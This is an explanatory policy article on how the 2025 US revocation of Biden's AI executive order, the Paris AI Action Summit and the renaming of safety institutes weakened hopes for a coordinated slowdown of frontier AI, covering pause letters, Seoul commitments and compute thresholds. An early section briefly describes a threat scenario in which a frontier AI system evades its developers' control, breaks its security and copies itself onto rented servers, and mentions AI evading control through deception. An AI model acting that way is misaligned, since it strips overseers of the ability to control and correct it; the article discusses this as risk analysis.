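# The 2025 US deregulatory turn and fading hopes for a coordinated AI slowdown

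## What was a coordinated AI slowdown, and how close was one before 2025?

A coordinated AI slowdown is an agreement among companies or states to advance AI capabilities more slowly than each would alone. For years, even people who feared AI mostly dismissed the idea. From late 2022 some of them began to argue for it in public, and within eighteen months governments and leading AI companies were signing documents about the dangers of advanced AI. From January 2025, US federal AI policy moved away from safety rules and towards speed and national advantage. Many people who had hoped for a slowdown concluded from this deregulatory turn that agreement could no longer restrain competition. Less was lost than their reaction might suggest, because no company or government had taken on a binding duty to build AI more slowly.

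The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. In March 2023 the frontier was OpenAI's GPT-4, but a limit set at GPT-4's level would now cover ordinary commercial products.

The usual reason for wanting to slow AI development is that nobody yet knows how to make much stronger systems reliably safe. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) lists the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as an open research question. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that even a couple of years' delay would be very valuable, because safety research would continue, and public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. She also cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%.

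People who worry about AI catastrophe picture it in two rather different ways. In one, a rogue AI system, or a group of AI agents acting together, pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a frontier system breaks through its security and copies itself onto rented servers.

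In the other picture, the selection argument, people lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Competition favours whoever hands more control to AI, so a firm or an army that keeps people in charge falls behind one that does not.

### Four kinds of brake, and what makes one hold

The simplest slowdown is a pause, in which everyone stops training stronger models for a fixed period. Under a halt at a capability threshold, developers continue until a model reaches a defined level of danger, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, and then stop until their safeguards are good enough.

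A speed limit lets work continue at a capped rate. OpenAI floated two versions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the leading developers at some point agree to limit the growth of compute, the computing power used to train new models. In May 2023, the company suggested capping the annual growth rate of frontier capability.

A treaty can include any of these rules and binds states to follow them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a treaty that caps the compute used to train a model. Finke points out that such a cap would slow progress but not stop it, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with restrictions on research and controls on chip exports to countries that don't join. Treaty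 proposals are still appearing, including a July 2026 call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, covered in Axios' *First look* (2026).

Any slowdown among rivals needs a shared rule, a way to check compliance and a penalty for breaking the rule. Cautious rivals fall behind if they slow down alone, and even with a shared rule they have to trust the others to comply unless there are checks and penalties. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes on AI risk, warned in *We're Not Ready* that badly designed regulation could create an "honor system", in which the people most concerned about risk drop out of AI development while the less concerned race ahead.

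The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how these requirements fit together in a pause between two rival countries. Both gain from pausing because catastrophe becomes less likely and neither falls behind, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring deters this, and the pause can hold as long as the monitoring it needs costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

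Monitoring a pause is a continuing expense that grows over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster and leaves its rival less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Two years into the pause it would need only 5.74 months, but the agreement would already have failed at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are assumed, so the exact months mean little, but the example is useful for showing why the expense grows.

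Some checking of compliance looks feasible. Frontier training may continue to require large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), though more efficient algorithms could make monitoring harder. Penalizing a great power for breaking an agreement looks harder. Finke considers sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council and a scheme in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI hardware. Without such keys, the main deterrent is the damage to the violator's reputation.

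### The case for slowing down

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published her essay in December 2022 without seeking signatures. She wrote it largely for people who already took the danger seriously. She thought they had put enormous effort into the technical problem of making AI safe but had dismissed the political problem of slowing it down as too ambitious.

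She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from risky work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. She did not consider any of this radical, and her precedents included human cloning, nuclear energy and the moratorium that early genetic engineers placed on their own experiments.

The standard objection to a slowdown was that China or some careless company would go ahead anyway. Grace replied that people were assuming the wrong game. In her simple model, two players each hold ten units of wealth, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then added a chance that building destroys everything for both. The table gives one player's payoff.

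| Chance that building ruins everyone | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary arms race) | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Even odds | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the top row, a player's best move is to build regardless of what the rival does, and in the bottom row it is never to build. In the middle row, the best move is to copy the rival, so two players who can each see the other holding back have no reason to start building. With these payoffs, the arms race continues while the chance of ruin is below 45%, and neither player has a reason to build when it is above 90%.

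Grace stressed that the numbers were made up, but the model explains much of the later disagreement. Governments that think ruin unlikely are in the top row, where only a penalty can keep them to a deal. In the middle row, reliable checks might be nearly enough.

She tentatively favoured trying, but said she was undecided about particular measures. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expected regulation to fail and to turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubted that restraint by a few careful companies would delay advanced AI by much more than a year before a less careful company built it.

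### The six-month pause

Three months later, the question reached the newspapers through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute, and said that point had come.

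When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for *Fortune*, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

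The letter met only one of the three requirements for an agreement, a rule, and that rule was only a request. It named no inspector, method of verification or penalty, and it did not bind its signatories. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, for the Future of Life Institute, that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed the regulation that had followed, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but judged the most powerful systems "still largely ungoverned".

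The letter's demand for a six-month pause had few defenders. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, said six months would be better than nothing but declined to sign because the letter was "asking for too little". When the Centre for Effective Altruism held a debate on pausing AI later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the plain six-month version, according to *Pause For Thought* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Many participants had signed the letter to support various stronger positions that it blended together.

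Some of the problems with a six-month pause were practical. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, progress might come in one jump instead of gradually, a problem known as compute overhang. The companies most likely to comply were also the ones that cared most about safety.

Some people preferred to wait and pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have better models to study. The leading lab could do that alone by using its lead to work on safety, if it could recognise the moment and knew how big its lead was. Others wanted a pause until a regulator was in place, or a total stop.

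Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought a pause would backfire. She expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries outside it, or to work remotely for labs there, and she expected hostility between the countries inside and outside. Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might prove impossible to end on schedule, like other moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent. OpenAI, a leading developer, already opposed a stop in 2023. It said that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. But it was open to a limit on the speed of AI development, and in the same post it proposed an international inspectorate for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

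### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). People still bring it up mainly because the United States and China both signed. The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through loss of control.

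Their commitments were modest. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The text does not limit capability or pace, provide for inspections or set consequences for ignoring it. It does not mention competition between developers or between states, so it does not address the selection argument. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

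The company promises came closer to a slowdown. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Zhipu, the only Chinese developer in the group. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

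On paper that is a halt at a capability threshold, but AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary. Each of the sixteen companies set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so there was no shared standard. Each company also judged whether it had crossed its thresholds, and could keep commercially sensitive details from the public. The text allowed each company's approach to "evolve", and a company that changed its approach had only to explain the change publicly.

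Two agreements at the Seoul summit committed governments to further work. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to develop common thresholds together over the following months, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to launch a network of public AI safety institutes, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024).

Many of the companies did publish frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that such policies set conditions for halting development. But outsiders mostly could not tell whether a company had broken its word. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found their commitments too vague to show whether anyone had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice already in use at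 any of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Well-informed people were still hopeful at Seoul. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was pleased to see companies agree to set out red lines. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw a foundation for national laws. None of them claimed the commitments could already slow AI development. Their hopes depended on each summit strengthening the promises of the last, and the companies' frameworks were due at the next one, in Paris in February 2025.

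## What did revoking the 2023 executive order remove?

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, three weeks before the companies' safety frameworks were due in Paris. The order was the closest thing the federal government had to a safety rule for frontier developers, but it never limited what anyone could build. It required a handful of companies to tell the government what they were training and how their safety tests had gone. Most of its other instructions were to federal agencies.

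### What developers had to report

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such risks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

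Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who held each model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

The testing duty was weaker than it sounds because the reporting clause did not oblige companies to run red-team tests. The order expected the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

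It is hard to know what a model can do before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. It set these lines, which applied until Commerce wrote better ones:

| What had to be reported | Reporting line |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

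An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs operate well below the theoretical maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model fairly quickly, whether or not anyone had yet used them that way.

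The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000.

The reporting duty gave the government no veto. A company could report a training run and alarming test results, then release the model anyway. The order provided some of the monitoring a slowdown would need, but it set no limit on the pace of AI development and no capability threshold to check companies against.

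### What was in force by January 2025

Commerce quickly used its new power, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share their safety test results.

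Commerce wanted a continuing record, which a single survey could not provide. Its proposed rule, published that September in the Federal Register (2024), would have required companies to report every quarter any training run or cluster above the reporting threshold, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

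| Part of the order | Who had to act | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models, safety tests and clusters | Developers and cluster owners | Compulsory survey carried out; quarterly rule only proposed |
| Reports on foreign customers training large models | US cloud companies | Only proposed |
| Guidance on AI risk and testing | NIST | Main guide for generative AI published; guidance on misuse of dual-use models still a draft |
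| Risk assessments for critical infrastructure | Federal agencies | First round complete |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | Federal agencies | In force |

Most of the order's text covered the kind of work in the last three rows. AGORA's policy archive entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government, not the private sector. Many of these tasks had deadlines that had passed long before the order was revoked. Agencies told the White House that they had finished all the 90-day tasks by late January 2024, and the revocation did not undo risk assessments that were already complete.

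### The revocation, step by step

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. This immediately halted implementation of its main safety and transparency requirements for developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The revocation also removed the instructions behind the reporting rule and the cloud rule.

Three days later, the Trump administration issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it US policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

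The new order did not cancel everything agencies had done under the old one. It required three White House officials (the science adviser, the national security adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto) to review all of it immediately and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or hindered it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they had to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The order set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require the officials to publish their findings.

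It was more specific about the Office of Management and Budget, which had 60 days to revise two of its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements came out in April 2025 and kept more of the old requirements than might be expected given the politics. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems, and test and assess "high-impact" uses before relying on them. In May, a separate order on biological research required officials to revise or replace another product of Biden's order, the framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

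### From Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because Biden's order had prompted Commerce to create it within NIST but had not itself established it. The institute's work was voluntary, and it could not require developers to hand over models or block a release. It wrote guidance and tested models, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

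On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test AI systems for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also directed it to assess foreign AI systems, including checking them for back doors and covert foreign influence, and to resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies.

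So the government kept its testing body and much of the testing agenda. The change matters more for international coordination, because the American member of the safety-institute network planned at Seoul now had instructions to guard US industry against other countries' rules. That is a poor starting point for agreeing on common limits, although a body that can test dangerous capabilities would still be useful if governments ever wanted such limits.

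### Would the rule have caught the models of 2026?

If the reporting rule had survived with its original threshold of 10^26 operations, most Claude models released in 2026 would apparently have fallen below it. That December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published unusually detailed information about how the company trains Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal about how to pace AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that these models had used fewer operations than the threshold and that some had set new performance records.

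Those models would have fallen below the reporting threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and found it to be among the most capable in the world, and its training compute would still not have triggered a duty to report it.

The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Commerce's proposed rule counted that stage too, so the two can be compared directly.

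The rule would probably still have covered some models. The commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26 operations. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when the order was revoked, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, the strongest models from several companies would have been well above the threshold.

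Companies also had to report large computing clusters, regardless of how much compute any one model had used. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need about 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Under the Federal Register proposal, a company that both held such a cluster and developed dual-use models would also have to report on training, weights and safety tests. An AI company that rented all its computing power might have avoided this requirement, but its cloud provider would still have had to report the cluster.

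The 10^26 threshold was above the leading models from the beginning. In September 2024 Commerce said it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the model or cluster thresholds. Not all leading models passed it later. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

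A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated mainly because algorithms improve. Nesov roughly guessed that methods available in 2026 gave about three times as much capability per operation. If that is right, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to match a model that had taken 3 × 10^26, and would no longer exceed the threshold.

Biden's order anticipated some of this by requiring Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. But Commerce expected computing power to keep rising and said that updates might limit how many more companies the rule covered, which suggests it was considering higher thresholds. To keep covering models like most of the 2026 Claudes, it would have had to lower the thresholds or base them on what models can do. The order's definition of a dual-use model would have allowed thresholds based on capabilities, but someone would have had to test the models first.

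### Was the order a barrier?

The Trump administration's main complaint was that Biden's order held back American companies. When the White House issued the new order, it called the old order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. The new order also said that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That complaint makes most sense as an objection to the parts of Biden's order on equity and civil rights. It has little bearing on whether a company should report tests of whether its AI models could help someone make biological weapons.

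Commerce had estimated the burden of the proposed rule at 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents together. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Agencies have an interest in making such estimates look small, and the real figure could have been several times higher, but even that would have been trivial for companies that spent tens of millions of dollars training a model below the reporting threshold. The reports were to be confidential, and the proposed rule did not make companies wait for permission to train. It is hard to see how the rule could have slowed American AI much.

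The legal objection was better. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued in a brief that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. Earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible production and supply-chain crises, whereas Mercatus thought the AI reporting requirement amounted to regulation. The Commerce Department answered that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity increasingly relied on AI, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them. It even said the reports would help it decide whether to encourage the development of more such models.

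Commerce's case is reasonable for an occasional industry survey but looks weaker for permanent quarterly reports on commercial models that the military might never buy. An act of Congress written for AI would have given the rule a stronger legal basis, which a new president could not have removed in a day.

Critics of the revocation can accept that point and still object that no compulsory federal requirement replaced the reporting duty. CAISI could ask companies for access, but companies could decline, and those most likely to decline may be the ones with the most worrying test results. Advance notice would have been especially useful, because six months' warning of a very large training run gives officials time to ask questions before the model exists. Any future agreement to slow down would also need this kind of information.

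### How much of the effect was a signal

Revoking the order removed little in strictly legal terms. Developers were free to train and release the same models on 21 January 2025 as on 19 January. The country lost two unfinished rules and a reporting duty that Commerce had enforced through one survey. It also lost the chance to build on them, which may have been the larger loss, because a later government could have tightened a permanent reporting system. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could demand such reports again for as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

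The revocation's remaining effect was to signal what Washington wanted, which matters because rivals choose their own pace partly by guessing at each other's. Biden's order said that the United States should lead in AI and promised to attract the world's AI talent, but it also committed the government to promoting safety principles with "other nations, including our competitors". The Trump administration kept the aim of leading, restated it as dominance, and put nothing in its order about working with other countries on safety.

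## What changed at the Paris AI Action Summit?

France hosted the third summit in the series on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Governments mostly discussed how to promote AI, whereas the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul had focused mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. US Vice President JD Vance argued against safety regulation in his speech, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the final statement, though China did. The change of agenda probably mattered more than the two refusals, which got most of the attention, because signing committed a government to so little.

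### An agenda of investment and adoption

The French government replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and by "action" it largely meant adopting AI, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people representing 30 countries. France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus harder but helped President Emmanuel Macron promote France to investors. He announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments and advertised French nuclear power as a ready source of electricity for AI.

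The European Union leaned the same way. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and added €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) quoted a *New York Times* reporter's view that Europe "appears to be having second thoughts" about its strict AI laws. Macron still supported regulation, however, and told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

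People who worked on AI safety also came to Paris but mostly met at side events. The first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, had come out a week earlier. CSIS reported that none of the companies that had published the safety frameworks promised in Seoul presented them at the summit. The companies showed new products instead.

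### What the statement said

The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. They agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

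The practical steps were a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI and work.

The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" (roughly, that it will spread false or misleading content) and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had signed a warning about catastrophic harm and loss of control, but the Paris text mentions neither. It also leaves out the shared danger thresholds that governments had agreed in Seoul to develop.

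A draft that the newsletter Transformer obtained before the summit and published as *Leaked* already made little mention of AI risks. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, said the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and noted that it had nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems.

The organisers had a reasonable case for breadth. Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France led a working group on AI governance that included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Over seven months, the group looked for points of agreement on topics from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item among many, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI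 Summit* (2025) reports that Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, opened the summit by calling for inclusion and consensus.

Most countries will never train a frontier model, so a meeting only about catastrophic risk gives them little to do. They have good reason to care more about access, jobs and electricity. But a coordinated slowdown needs agreement among the few countries that do build frontier AI. Inviting fifty others does little to produce that agreement and, if anything, makes a specific text harder to write.

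### Vance's argument

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes in his first address abroad as vice president. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

He first argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that a new industrial revolution would never come if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks.

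Vance also said that small firms faced endless legal costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users instead. Large companies, he said, often asked for rules themselves. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Finally, Vance argued that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He said the United States led in AI and intended to keep its lead, with the most powerful systems built at home on American chips. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies and said that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never proved worthwhile.

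Vance was right that established companies can benefit from rules their smaller rivals cannot afford, but this depends on which companies a rule covers. Biden's proposed reporting rule would have covered so few companies that it would have had little effect on start-ups. Vance's main examples, the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, concern personal data and online content, so they provide little evidence about the cost of testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon.

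The talk of winning is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. If AI is a contest that goes to whoever builds most, a leader that agrees to slow down gives up some of its lead. In Katja Grace's model, this ordinary arms race depends on a low chance of ruin, and Vance did not argue that the chance was low. He was open to international cooperation and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. Such regimes could include common technical standards but hardly a shared limit on speed.

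*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Von der Leyen spoke straight after Vance, who did not stay to listen.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

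The US government gave no immediate explanation, Reuters reported. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Transformer had predicted trouble over similar wording when it published the draft. If these accounts are right, the United States was objecting to this language rather than rejecting a safety agreement, since the statement contained very little on safety.

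Britain did give reasons. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated these reasons almost word for word and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

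The statement covered only civil uses of AI, which makes the security complaint a little awkward. A note at the top, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), says that this followed the approach of previous summits, the first of which Britain had hosted. But the complaint had some force, because a civil statement could still have dealt with criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons.

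Some observers doubted the British government's official reasons for refusing to sign the summit declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to say exactly what in the text the government disagreed with. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in the university's *Expert Comment* that the refusal reflected both alignment with Washington and an older preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street insisted, "This isn't about the US". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

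*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, was more charitable. It took the refusal and Britain's continued spending on AI governance as signs that the country might be defending what it had started at Bletchley.

Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which CSIS treated as part of the same retreat from the word "safety". The new name matched the government's stated concern with national security. Almost four months later, the United States also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities continued under both new names, but the changes signaled to other governments how Britain and the United States now preferred to justify it.

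### A "missed opportunity"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to help measure risks such as AI-assisted weapons and systems acting on their own, to prepare for a large shock to the labour market, and to require companies to be open about their safety plans.

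Amodei's first demand, however, was that democracies stay ahead in AI and stop authoritarian states from using it for military dominance. He asked for more attention to the supply of chips to help achieve this. The best-known complaint that Paris had neglected safety therefore came from the head of a leading developer who also thought democracies had to win. Amodei and Vance disagreed sharply about regulation, but neither proposed that the United States slow down.

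The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague. The Deccan Herald quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, calling ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". The United States also declined to sign, but for almost the opposite reason.

Other critics were less concerned about catastrophe than about the summit's overall direction. Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the prominence of military AI on the agenda as a "takeover of AI race logics". Some European officials, disappointed with the results, told CSIS that they might ask for no more summits and instead work through existing bodies such as those of the United Nations.

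### Would two more signatures have slowed anything?

Signing the summit statement would almost certainly not have made the United States slow AI development. The statement sets no limit on what anyone may build and includes no means of checking and no penalty. eWeek described it as a non-binding pledge. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's member governments had approved it by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, which suggests they found little in it to dispute. China took on no duty to develop AI more slowly when it signed, and the United States would not have either.

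The most definite promise on governance was to start two UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly had already agreed to both in its Global Digital Compact. Despite the missing signatures in Paris, the first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

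A better argument for the importance of Paris is that the summit broke an expected sequence. People who were hopeful after Seoul thought governments would next turn voluntary company promises into shared standards, and Paris was the obvious place to begin. A statement with a timetable for common danger thresholds would not have slowed AI in 2025, but it would have kept governments working on thresholds that a later slowdown could use. Washington was not solely to blame for the loss, because France had chosen a different agenda and the leaked draft already said little about risk before Vance spoke.

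### New Delhi, a year later

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at about 300,000 and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration. The table compares it with the Paris text, using the list of endorsers in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

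| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | One paragraph, praising Bletchley and Seoul | A section on "Secure and Trusted AI"; the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |

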